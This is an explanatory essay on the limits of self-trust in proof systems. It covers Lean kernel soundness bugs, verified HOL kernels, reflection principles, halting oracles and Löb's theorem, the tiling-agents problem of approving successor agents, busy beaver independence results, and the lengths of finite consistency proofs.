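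Even this unfinished work exposed a bug in Lean itself. Lean stores a number with each expression to record whether the expression contains variables of a certain kind. If the expression was nested deeply enough, the number overflowed to 0, and Lean treated the expression as if it had no such variables. This made it possible to derive a false equation between two universes. Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove a lemma about the code.

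Lean's developers fixed two more soundness bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Then Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof relied on a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The developers released a fix within an hour of a report that reduced the problem to a short proof of ⊥.

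Independent checkers help with such bugs but aren't a guarantee. One checker, nanoda, didn't have this fault, but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both the fault and a separate bug in nanoda.

These were all faults in code. A complete proof that the kernel is faithful would have exposed them, and Lean could in principle contain such a proof. Proving that Lean's logic is sound is a separate problem, and according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody has yet formalised a proof of it. Carneiro plans to formalise a proof of consistency that assumes large cardinals.

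### Higher-order logic and its missing universe

HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, or HOL, in which one can make statements about all functions and all sets of a given type. Every function in HOL is total, but it need not be computable. Anyone trying to verify HOL in HOL therefore faces the problem of self-trust, even though the question of whether programs halt does not arise.

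John Harrison verified the kernel of HOL Light twice in 2006. He first left out the axiom of infinity and proved the rest consistent in ordinary HOL Light. He then included the axiom of infinity, but had to do the proof in HOL Light strengthened with another axiom, which supplies a very large type.

*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) uses Isabelle/HOL to locate the point where a stronger system becomes necessary. Without the axiom of infinity, HOL has a model with one individual, two truth values, and finitely many functions of each type. Everything the logic proves is true in this model, and ⊥ is not, so the logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply because this logic is too weak to express arithmetic.

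The same method works if we add the infinitely many sentences "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3", and so on. A proof of ⊥ could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true.

The axiom of infinity is different because no finite model satisfies it. It says that some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same output twice and misses at least one individual. Adding one to 0, 1, 2 and so on is such a function, since it never gives 0. A standard model must therefore contain an infinite set, all functions on it, all functions on those, and so on without end. Isabelle/HOL has a type for each of these levels but can't prove that any single type is big enough for all of them, which the model requires. Benzmüller and Kirchner use Gödel's theorem to argue that no other method could prove HOL with infinity and the axiom of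 choice consistent in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that system consistent after adding a universe of sets to Isabelle/HOL.

Harrison's successors extended the result towards a checker that people can run. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues covered HOL's rules for new definitions and generated an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes gaps in the original code that this work closed. For example, the original code's language allowed text to be changed after it was created, so a user could edit a theorem after proving it. The Candle project later produced a complete verified version of HOL Light on top of CakeML. The soundness theorem explicitly assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists.

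The four projects compare as follows:

| Project | Proofs done in | Is the code faithful? | Is the logic sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Milawa, then HOL4 | Yes, down to machine code | Yes, proved in HOL4 |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | Yes for most of Rocq, if Rocq normalises and its recursion check is correct | The normalisation assumption implies consistency |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Partly proved | Consistency argued on paper, assuming large cardinals |
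| Candle | HOL4 | Yes, down to machine code | Yes, if a large enough universe of sets exists |

### Putting the reflection principle to work in HOL4

Two years after defending MIRI's work in the exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein used this research to implement a form of the reflection principle, "if φ is provable, then φ", in HOL4. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes the implementation, which assumes that a large cardinal exists.

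The assumption lets them construct a model of HOL inside HOL4. Because HOL's rules are sound, any statement φ that HOL proves is true in this model. The model has its own copies of the numbers, functions and so on, so the truth of φ in the model does not yet establish φ. Their program takes a statement φ and produces a HOL4 proof that connects φ with its copy in the model. With that proof, HOL4 can derive φ from the fact that HOL proves φ. Each φ needs a separate proof because HOL, like arithmetic, can't define its own truth.

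Kumar had earlier shown that a model of set theory in HOL would yield a model of HOL in HOL, and Fallenstein and Kumar then derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

This is consistent with Löb's theorem because "provable" here means provable in HOL without the large cardinal assumption, while the argument itself uses that assumption. An agent that reasons in the stronger system could approve a successor that reasons in plain HOL, but not one that keeps the extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar also extended the method to model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to do so.

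## What a perfect answer to every halting question would add

A total language avoids the halting problem by leaving out every program that might run forever. Another way to avoid it is to keep all programs and imagine a halting oracle, a device that answers every halting question correctly. No program can do this, so the oracle is only a thought experiment. But if the Löbian obstacle came from undecidable halting, an agent with a halting oracle would not face it.

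### Adding the oracle's answers to arithmetic

If a program halts, PA can already prove that it does, so the oracle can add only facts about programs that never halt. Let T₁ be PA with a new axiom "p never halts on x" for every program p and input x for which this is true. This theory is much stronger than the T₁ in the earlier chain of theories. The new axioms are all true, so T₁ is sound if PA is.

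T₁ settles every halting question, because PA proves the positive answers and the new axioms supply the negative ones. If PA is consistent, T₁ also proves that it is, because PA's consistency is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts.

T₁ even proves the reflection statement □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ still means "provable in PA". There are two cases:

- **PA proves φ.** Then T₁ proves φ as well, and □φ → φ follows trivially.
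- **PA does not prove φ.** Then the search for a PA-proof of φ never halts, and T₁ has an axiom to that effect. So T₁ proves ¬□φ, and □φ → φ follows because its condition is false.

The same argument works for any theory U with mechanically recognisable axioms, as long as T₁ proves those axioms. If U proves φ, so does T₁, and if U does not, the search for a U-proof of φ is another program that never halts. PA together with all its reflection statements is such a theory. Adding that theory's own reflection statements gives another, and so on. T₁ therefore proves the reflection statements for every theory in this chain, starting with PA, whereas an agent in the chain could trust only the theories below its own.

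### Löb's theorem for the stronger theory

No program can recognise T₁'s axioms, because a program that did could also list every pair of program and input that never halts, which is impossible. The usual version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers only theories whose axioms a program can recognise, so it does not cover T₁.

But arithmetic can still describe proofs in T₁. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, and we can combine finitely many programs that never halt into one program that runs them in parallel and halts if any of them does. So T₁ proves φ exactly when there is a program p that never halts (on some fixed input) and PA proves "if p never halts, then φ". This is a statement about numbers, which logicians write as [1]φ.

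Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, study a series of such notions. A sentence is Π₁ if it has the form "every number passes this mechanical check", which is equivalent to saying that a particular program never halts. Π₂ sentences have the form "for every number there is another such that the pair passes this check", and each further level adds one more "every" or "some". A sentence is n-provable in a theory if it follows from that theory together with all true Πₙ sentences. Provability in T₁ is 1-provability in PA.

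The notion [1] satisfies the three derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T₁ proves φ, then T₁ proves [1]φ. The proof of φ relies on some program p that never halts and on a PA-proof of "if p never halts, then φ". T₁ has an axiom stating that p never halts, and it can check the PA-proof.
- **D2.** T₁ proves [1](φ → ψ) → ([1]φ → [1]ψ). If one proof relies on p and the other on q, the combined proof relies on a program that runs p and q in turn.
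- **D3.** T₁ proves [1]φ → [1][1]φ. This is the argument for D1 carried out inside the theory.

For PA, D3 depends on the fact that if a program halts, PA proves that it does. For T₁, D3 also requires that if a program never halts, T₁ proves that it doesn't. T₁ can do this because it has the oracle's answers as axioms, so the axioms that make T₁ strong also make D3 hold.

The diagonal lemma applies to [1] as it does to any property that a formula can express. The twelve lines of Löb's proof therefore work with [1] in place of □ and T₁ in place of PA:

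> If T₁ proves [1]φ → φ, then T₁ proves φ.

The oracle gives T₁ the reflection principle for PA but not for T₁ itself.

When φ is ⊥, it follows that T₁ cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. T₁ is consistent exactly when every program that PA proves to halt does halt. If PA proved that p halts although p never does, T₁ would be inconsistent, because it would have the axiom that p never halts. Conversely, if T₁ proves ⊥, we can combine the axioms used in the proof into one program that never halts but that PA proves to halt. For each program p, T₁ can prove that if PA proves p halts, then p halts, but it cannot prove the general statement that this holds for every program.

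T₁ can, however, prove the general statement that if PA proves a program never halts, then the program runs forever. If such a program did halt, PA would also prove that it halts and would therefore be inconsistent, but T₁ proves that PA is consistent.

T₁ can prove that some theories are consistent but cannot prove the reflection principle for them. For example, if ZFC is consistent, T₁ proves that it is. ZFC proves that every program that PA proves to halt does halt, because ZFC can define truth for arithmetic and show that PA is sound. T₁ can prove that ZFC proves this statement, but it cannot prove the statement itself, so it does not prove "if ZFC proves this statement, then it is true".

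A stronger oracle leads to the same result one level up. If T₂ is PA with all true Π₂ sentences, it proves [1]φ → φ for every φ by the two cases above, but it does not prove the reflection principle for T₂. *Topological interpretations of provability logic* (Beklemishev and Gabelaia, 2012) describes Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP, which has a separate provability operator for every n and includes Löb's theorem as an axiom for each one.

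Japaridze originally interpreted the operators using the ω-rule, as *Münchhausen provability* (2019) explains. This rule lets a reasoner conclude that every number has a property from infinitely many separate proofs, one for each number. For example, a reasoner could conclude that p never halts from proofs that p has not halted after 1 step, after 2 steps, and so on. Konstantin Ignatiev, following Japaridze, worked out the logic for n-provability. Kolmakov and Beklemishev also mention a version that allows one use of the ω-rule. For n = 1, it proves the same sentences as the version with extra axioms. So Löb's theorem would also apply to an observer who could watch a program forever and then report that it never stopped.

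PA can prove that T₁ proves □φ → φ, because the argument from two cases needs very little arithmetic. But PA can't then conclude □φ → φ, because that would require a proof in PA that what T₁ proves is true. Kolmakov and Beklemishev determined which sentences PA can prove to be 1-provable. They are the sentences that follow when we repeatedly add reflection statements to PA, through an infinite series of stages whose length is the ordinal ε₀.

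### What an agent could do with an oracle

An oracle would help the agent with the robot arm in some cases. Suppose a program, run on an exact description of what follows an action, would halt whenever harm occurred. An ordinary action such as stirring the batter would then be safe if the program never halted. The agent could ask the oracle whether the program halts and act on the answer without looking for a proof. It could also approve a successor that used the oracle only in this way, because it would need to assume only that the oracle's answers are correct.

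The difficulty returns when the action is to switch on another agent that consults the oracle, because the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. The halting proof also applies to programs that use an oracle, and shows that none of them can decide, for every such program, whether it halts. The first agent can still look for a proof in T₁ that the new agent is safe. But if the new agent also acts on proofs in T₁, the first agent needs to prove [1]safe(b) → safe(b) in T₁, and Löb's theorem applies again.

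Vladimir Slepnev's toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* focuses on this choice of successors. A program X has an oracle, as powerful as a halting oracle, that tells it whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. Someone asks X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser.

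All the versions of X in the table say yes to chocolate. They differ in when they accept Y.

| X accepts Y if | Is X a winner? | Which successors does X accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | None |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | Only exact copies |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | Yes, if PA is sound | Provable winners, but not X itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" | No | Every program, including losers |
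| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes, if PA is sound | Provable winners, X itself and modified versions of X |

X, the version that accepts only provable winners, rejects itself. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would prove that X does not accept N, and therefore that PA has no proof that N is a winner. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The oracle therefore correctly reports that PA has no proof that X is a winner, so X says no.

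The version of X that accepts Y exactly when PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" obviously accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Let Y be any program, and suppose the quoted sentence has a proof. Then X accepts Y, so if X is a winner, Y is too, by the definition of a winner. So PA proves that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence, and X accepts Y. Since Y can be any program, X also accepts N and is therefore a loser.

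The last version in the table counts steps. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. X can't lose in one step, because it always accepts chocolate. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then no program it accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and the same argument rules out every larger number of steps.

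This X accepts itself because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. PA can prove this without any claim about its own reliability. We need the soundness of PA only to argue from outside PA that X is a winner. PA cannot prove that X is a winner, for the same reason as before, so the version that accepts only provable winners would reject this X.

The solution therefore resembles the contract in the earlier robot arm example. X compares its successor with itself, and X's designers trust PA. The model uses an oracle to ignore what X should do while a proof search is still running. The oracle doesn't make the agent that demands proof of victory accept itself, and the agent that counts steps wouldn't need PA's reflection principle even without the oracle.

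### Would a complete theory trust itself?

T₁ settles every halting question but not every sentence of arithmetic, since it neither proves nor disproves its own consistency. In the 2013 exchange, Steinhardt suggested that a theory that settled everything would also trust itself.

A natural argument for this assumes that U is sound and complete, so it proves either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. The statement "if U proves φ, then φ" is true because U is sound. A sound and complete theory proves every true sentence in its language, so U should prove this one.

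The argument assumes that U's language has a sentence that means "U proves φ". The only sound and complete theory in the language of arithmetic is true arithmetic, which consists of all true sentences about numbers. It proves the reflection statements for PA, T₁ and T₂. But "true arithmetic proves φ" means the same as "φ is true", and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic expresses truth for all sentences of arithmetic, so true arithmetic's own reflection principle can't be stated in its language. If a formula did express truth, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

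We could extend the language with a new symbol for truth in arithmetic, but by Tarski's argument the extended language still can't define truth for its own sentences.

Now suppose that U is complete and consistent, but not necessarily sound, and that it has a formula P that satisfies the derivability conditions. By Löb's theorem, U does not prove ¬P⊥, the statement of its own consistency. Since U is complete, it proves P⊥, the statement of its own inconsistency. It therefore also proves Pφ for every φ, because everything follows from a contradiction.

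We can define such a theory by starting with PA and the false axiom □⊥. We then go through all sentences of arithmetic in order, adding each one if this keeps the theory consistent and adding its negation otherwise. No program can carry this out, but the resulting theory is complete and consistent, and □ satisfies the derivability conditions in it.

For any sentence φ that this theory refutes, such as 2 = 1, the theory proves both that φ has a proof and that φ is false, so it refutes □φ → φ. PA only fails to prove such reflection statements, so settling every question has made things worse. Steinhardt's claim is false both for theories of this kind and for true arithmetic.

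### Correct answers that a theory cannot verify

An agent might not need a complete oracle if it only deals with programs up to a certain size. There are finitely many of these, so a finite table can list which of them halt. A program that looks up answers in the correct table is a perfect halting checker for them. Such a program exists for every size limit, even if nobody can tell which table is correct.

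People have worked out the table of which Turing machines halt for machines with few states. These machines use two symbols and start on a blank tape. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. An n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt, so anyone who knows BB(n) can reconstruct the whole table for n states, given enough time.

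Tibor Radó, who introduced the problem in 1962, wrote a year later that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady proved in 1983 that BB(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that no halting five-state machine runs longer, so BB(5) = 47,176,870.

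There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many are essentially the same, and the proof had to cover only 181,385,789. The collaboration published a list of these with a verified answer on whether each one halts. Most of the methods used to prove that a machine never halts are forms of abstract interpretation, applied to the configurations a machine could reach instead of the values of a program's variables.

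Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate all of the overall proof into Lean except the parts on two of these machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), those parts followed within eleven days.

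The six-state case is already much harder. BB(6) is larger than an exponential tower of twos whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. As of mid-November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed only a lower bound for it. Some six-state machines also appear to encode difficult mathematical problems, much as the Collatz program does.

No fixed consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms can verify busy beaver numbers beyond a certain size, even in principle. Consider a machine that goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If it has k states and ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(k). If it could, it could also check that the machine had not halted after BB(k) steps and conclude that it never would. ZFC would then have proved its own consistency. The same holds for every size above k, since we can add unused states. Aaronson concludes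 in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that any fixed set of axioms can prove only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

Researchers have been competing to make k as small as possible. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, under an assumption somewhat stronger than ZFC's consistency. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the later records, including these:

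| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1,919, then 748 |
| July 2024 | 643 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to formalise the result in Rocq. The machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF proves that a Turing machine runs forever exactly when ZFC does, so using ZF instead of ZFC makes no difference here.

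ZFC can verify the table for five states, since the proof of BB(5) can be carried out in ZFC, but it cannot verify the table for 215 states. Nobody knows where between these sizes it first fails. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already fails at 20 states and PA at 10.

The correct table for 215 states would have about 10¹²⁶² entries, so nobody could store it. But it exists, and a program that used it would never give a wrong answer about a machine of that size. ZFC can prove that any entry for a machine that halts is correct, because a record of the machine's run is enough for a proof. It cannot prove that all the entries for machines that never halt are correct, because one of them implies that ZFC is consistent.

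A stronger theory can verify more of the table. One example is ZFC with an axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. This theory proves that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts. But if the stronger theory is itself consistent, it cannot prove that a 493-state machine built by Matthew House runs forever.

Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that if we add the true value of BB(215) to PA as an axiom, PA can prove the consistency of ZFC, a much stronger theory, by running the 215-state machine for that many steps. But neither theory can prove that the number is correct, so an agent that acts only on proofs in PA or ZFC could not accept it from someone else.

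## What self-trust costs when proofs have a length limit

The halting problem and Löb's theorem both concern searches with no time limit, but real computers have limits. A finite search can settle whether a program halts within a trillion steps, or whether a sentence has a proof of at most a million symbols, so both problems become questions about how many resources are needed.

### Halting within t steps

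We can always find out whether a program p halts on an input x within t steps by running it for t steps, so the bounded version of the halting problem is decidable. But a limit of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write down, and a computer that carries out a trillion steps per second would need over 30 billion years to reach it.

A small change to the halting proof shows that no general method is much faster than running the program. Suppose H correctly determines whether any program halts on a given input within t steps, and takes at most t/2 steps to do so. Let q be a program that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts on p within t steps. If H answers "yes", q loops forever, and if H answers "no", q stops.

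When q runs on its own text, H is wrong if it answers "yes", because q then never halts. If H answers "no", q halts just after H finishes. This makes H wrong again unless H itself takes about t steps, in which case q halts only after more than t steps and "no" is correct.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve in the original time. Like the halting proof, the theorem restricts only methods that must work for every program. A ranking function can still show that a loop ends within a million passes without running the loop.

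Gödel asked a similar question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wanted to know how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula of pure logic has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every text of up to n symbols takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Gödel thought it quite possible that a machine could decide in only about n or n² steps, and such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

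Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, points out that this would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP is still unknown. Buss has proved only that an ordinary Turing machine needs at least some fixed fraction of n steps. His proof uses a formula F, corresponding to q, that amounts to "this machine does not accept F within so many steps".

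### Proving one instance at a time

Let □ₙφ be the sentence "φ has a PA-proof of at most n symbols". For any particular n and φ, PA proves □ₙφ → φ, by the same two cases that gave T₁ the reflection statements for PA. If φ has such a proof, PA proves φ. If it doesn't, PA can confirm this by checking every text of at most n symbols. T₁ needed the halting oracle's answers in the second case, but PA doesn't, because the search is finite. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out these proofs, because it applies to □ and not to □ₙ.

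The agent A with the robot arm can therefore prove "if T proves safe(b) in at most n symbols, then safe(b)" for any particular action b. This is the missing step in A's argument for switching on B, provided that B acts only on proofs of at most n symbols.

Like a consistency proof inside PA, such proofs would not reassure an outsider who doubts T, but A already acts on whatever T proves.

The difficulty is the length of the proof in the second case. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, and nobody could write out a proof that checks them all. Bounded self-trust is useful only if much shorter proofs exist.

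Logicians have mostly studied the case in which φ is ⊥. The sentence is then ¬□ₙ⊥, "no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols", which they call a finite consistency statement. A needs a very similar statement for the red button. It must again rule out a contradiction in T, but now only for proofs up to about the length of B's.

### Why the proofs cannot be very short

Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound in an unpublished manuscript of 1979. The argument follows Gödel's second incompleteness theorem but counts symbols. Let h(n) be the number of symbols that a theory T needs to verify one of its own proofs of n symbols, so that if φ has a T-proof of n symbols, T can prove □ₙφ in at most h(n) symbols. Here □ₙ now refers to proofs in T. This is the derivability condition D1 with a bound on proof length.

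1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ that T proves equivalent to "δ has no T-proof of at most n symbols".
2. Suppose δ has such a proof. T can verify it and prove □ₙδ in h(n) symbols. But T can also deduce ¬□ₙδ from δ. So T has a contradiction with a proof of roughly h(n) symbols.
3. T can carry out step 2 itself in a short proof. It therefore proves that if there is no contradiction of roughly h(n) symbols, then δ is true.
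4. A T-proof that there is no contradiction of that length thus becomes a proof of δ when we add a few lines. If T is consistent, step 2 shows that every proof of δ has more than n symbols. The proof we started with must have nearly that many.

Unlike Gödel's original sentence, δ can be proved in T, by checking all the texts of at most n symbols, but every proof of it is longer than n symbols.

The result depends on h(n), the work needed to verify a proof of n symbols. If h(n) is n², a proof of consistency up to m symbols needs about √m symbols. Friedman estimated h(n) as n² in 1979 but used the verification step twice, so he got only the fourth root of m. In *Goedel's Second* (2017), he presents the version that uses the step once and suspects that h(n) is much closer to n, perhaps n times a logarithmic factor.

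### Why they need not be very long

An outsider can show that T is consistent by arguing that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. PA can't make this argument about itself because it can't define truth for all its sentences. But it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols.

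For each n, PA can define truth for formulas of at most n symbols and use this definition to prove that every line of a proof of at most n symbols is true. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, but one more use of induction, applied to the truth definition, shows that all those of at most n symbols are true. Pavel Pudlák's handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) shows that, for theories with finitely many axioms, the whole proof has polynomial length, meaning that some fixed power of n, such as n³, limits its size. Pudlák had proved this in 1986, also for PA and the set theory ZF.

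The same proof gives □ₙφ → φ for every φ of at most n symbols, and it can cover all of B's possible actions at once. PA needs a different truth definition for each n, so the method does not produce a single proof that works for all n.

Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) surveys the results. It considers consistent theories that contain a certain weak arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. A theory is sequential if it can code any finite sequence of its objects as one object. The best bounds hold for proofs with an extra rule, which lets one name an object after proving it exists. The table gives the length of a theory's shortest proof that it cannot derive a contradiction in n symbols or fewer.

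| Theory | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these theories | n^ε, for some ε above 0 | Possibly more than any polynomial |
| PA, ZF, and sequential theories with finitely many axioms | n^ε, for some ε above 0 | A polynomial in n |
| Sequential theories with finitely many axioms, using the naming rule | A constant times n/(log n)² | A constant times n |

In the last row, the bounds differ only by a factor of (log n)² and the constants. For n = 1 million, they are about 2,500 and 1 million before multiplying by the constants. So a theory can rule out contradictions of up to n symbols with a proof not much longer than n symbols, which is far shorter than a proof that checks exponentially many texts.

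Proving that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than n still takes a very long proof when n is huge. On a mailing list, Timothy Chow gave the example "there is no PA proof of 0 = 1 of length less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰", a short sentence that PA can certainly prove if it is consistent. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)². Unless the constant is tiny, the proof needs at least about 10²⁹⁵ symbols.

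The length of these proofs can also depend on how a theory expresses things. Gödel–Bernays set theory proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC, but it adds classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. *The Lengths of Proofs* compares how the two theories prove that no ZFC proof of length N ends in a contradiction, where N is an exponential tower of n twos. Gödel–Bernays set theory can do this in about n² symbols, while ZFC needs at least N^ε, for some constant ε > 0. An agent that uses Gödel–Bernays set theory could therefore approve a ZFC-based successor whose proof-length limit is vastly higher than its own.

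### Vouching for a stronger theory

Pudlák's survey leaves open how long a theory's proofs must be to establish the finite consistency statements of a stronger theory. For each n, such a statement is that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a theory T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of T's finite consistency statements. A more specific conjecture is that this holds whenever T proves that S is consistent. PA would then have no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥.

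These conjectures are hard to prove because they imply that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP were equal to coNP, there would be a short certificate of failure whenever a search through exponentially many candidates was bound to fail. We could then design a single theory S with such certificates as axioms, and it would have short proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory.

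PA is known to have short proofs that some stronger theories have no contradiction up to a given length. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Freund and Pakhomov (2017) use a function that grows too fast for PA to prove that its calculation halts for every input. Slow consistency is the statement that, whenever the calculation halts for an input x, the part of PA with induction for formulas up to complexity x is consistent. PA does not prove this statement, but it has proofs of length polynomial in n that PA with slow consistency as an extra axiom has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols.

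PA can therefore prove, for each length limit, that a theory stronger than itself has no proof of a contradiction within that limit. In the earlier chain of theories, where proofs had no limit, each theory could prove only weaker ones trustworthy. Freund and Pakhomov also show that their method fails for the usual consistency statement, so their result does not refute Pudlák's conjecture.

### Propositional systems that check themselves

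Formulas of propositional logic contain only true-or-false variables joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". They can't express "for every number", but one can write a separate formula for each proof length n. The variables in that formula represent the symbols of a possible proof, and the formula is true for all values of its variables exactly when no text of length n proves a contradiction.

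A Frege system is a standard set of axioms and rules for propositional logic. *Propositional consistency proofs* (Buss, 1991) proves that, for each length n, a Frege system has a proof of size polynomial in n that no contradiction has a Frege proof of length n or less. As with PA, these proofs rely on formulas that define truth, in this case for propositional formulas of limited size.

Extended Frege systems also allow a single new variable to stand for a long formula. Buss showed that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of the consistency of extended Frege systems exactly when they can reproduce every extended Frege proof with at most a polynomial increase in size. *The Lengths of Proofs* conjectures that they can't. If that is right, Frege systems also lack polynomial-size proofs that extended Frege systems are consistent.

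Cook's 1975 paper *Feasibly Constructive Proofs and the Propositional Calculus* connected propositional proof systems to PV, a theory that proves equations between functions computable in polynomial time. If PV proves an equation, the propositional system extended resolution has polynomial-size proofs of it for each input size. PV can prove that a propositional system is sound exactly when PV can prove that extended resolution efficiently reproduces that system's proofs.

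Extended resolution can reproduce its own proofs, so PV proves that it is sound. Extended resolution therefore has polynomial-size proofs of its own soundness for each size. PV proves the general statement but can't prove its own consistency. According to *New manuscript on Cook's conjecture* (martdowd, 2022), Cook also conjectured that extended resolution has no polynomial-size proofs of PV's consistency.

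### Why separate instances are not enough

If PA is consistent, it proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most 10 symbols, of at most 1,000, and so on for each particular limit. But every proof has a finite length, so "for every n, no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove.

PA even proves that all the instances have proofs. *The Lengths of Proofs* gives the argument for theories of this kind. An inconsistent theory proves everything, and a consistent one can prove each instance by checking all the texts. To derive from this that all the instances are true, PA would need the assumption that what it proves is true, which is the reflection principle again.

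Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, argues that logicians have overlooked non-compact proofs. He calls a proof that every number has some property compact if its proofs of all the instances fit into one finitely axiomatised part of PA. Mostowski's 1952 proof that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts is not compact. A person may find a series of proofs convincing, but an agent that acts only on proofs in PA still needs a single PA-proof of the general statement before it can act on that statement.

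A theory can also be safe up to one proof-length limit and useless beyond it. *The Lengths of Proofs* describes an example that goes back to Rohit Parikh. The example adds a new property to arithmetic, with axioms stating that 0 has it, that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and that one enormous number lacks it. These axioms contradict each other, because counting up from 0 would eventually show that the enormous number has the property. Shorter derivations of the contradiction exist, but if the number is an exponential tower of 2¹⁰⁰ twos, even those are too long for anyone to construct. An agent with a realistic limit would never find the contradiction, but a successor with a high enough limit could use it to prove that every action is safe.

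Suppose A can use proofs of at most N symbols and wants to approve a successor with a limit of n. By the lower bound, approving a successor with a limit of a billion symbols would require a proof of at least about a million symbols, ignoring the constant. The known method gives a proof whose length is proportional to n. If that proof needed ten symbols for every symbol of the successor's limit, each agent could approve only a successor with at most a tenth of its own limit, and a limit of a trillion symbols would fall to ten or fewer after eleven replacements.

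Better proofs might let the limit stay the same or even grow slowly. Friedman thinks the numbers for realistic systems are unclear and important to research. In any case, no single instance is enough if B may raise its own limit whenever it gets more memory.

The designers could give A the axiom ¬□⊥. Each instance then follows by substituting a number for n, and the proof's length grows only with the number of digits in n. But A's theory would then be stronger than the theories of the successors it can approve this way, as in the chain of theories.

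### Hibbard's finite universe

Hibbard argued in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) that agents need not use Peano arithmetic or face its problems. According to the physics he cites, the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits, so every program in it has finite memory. Halting is decidable for such programs, because a program that runs for more steps than its memory has possible states must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever.

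A theory about a finite universe can also settle every question in its language. If the only objects are 0, 1 and 2, "every object has property F" means "0 has F, and 1 has F, and 2 has F". We can replace every "all" and "some" this way and then calculate whether the sentence is true. The theory is complete and consistent. Hibbard concluded that agents could use it to reason about their successors without meeting the Löbian obstacle.

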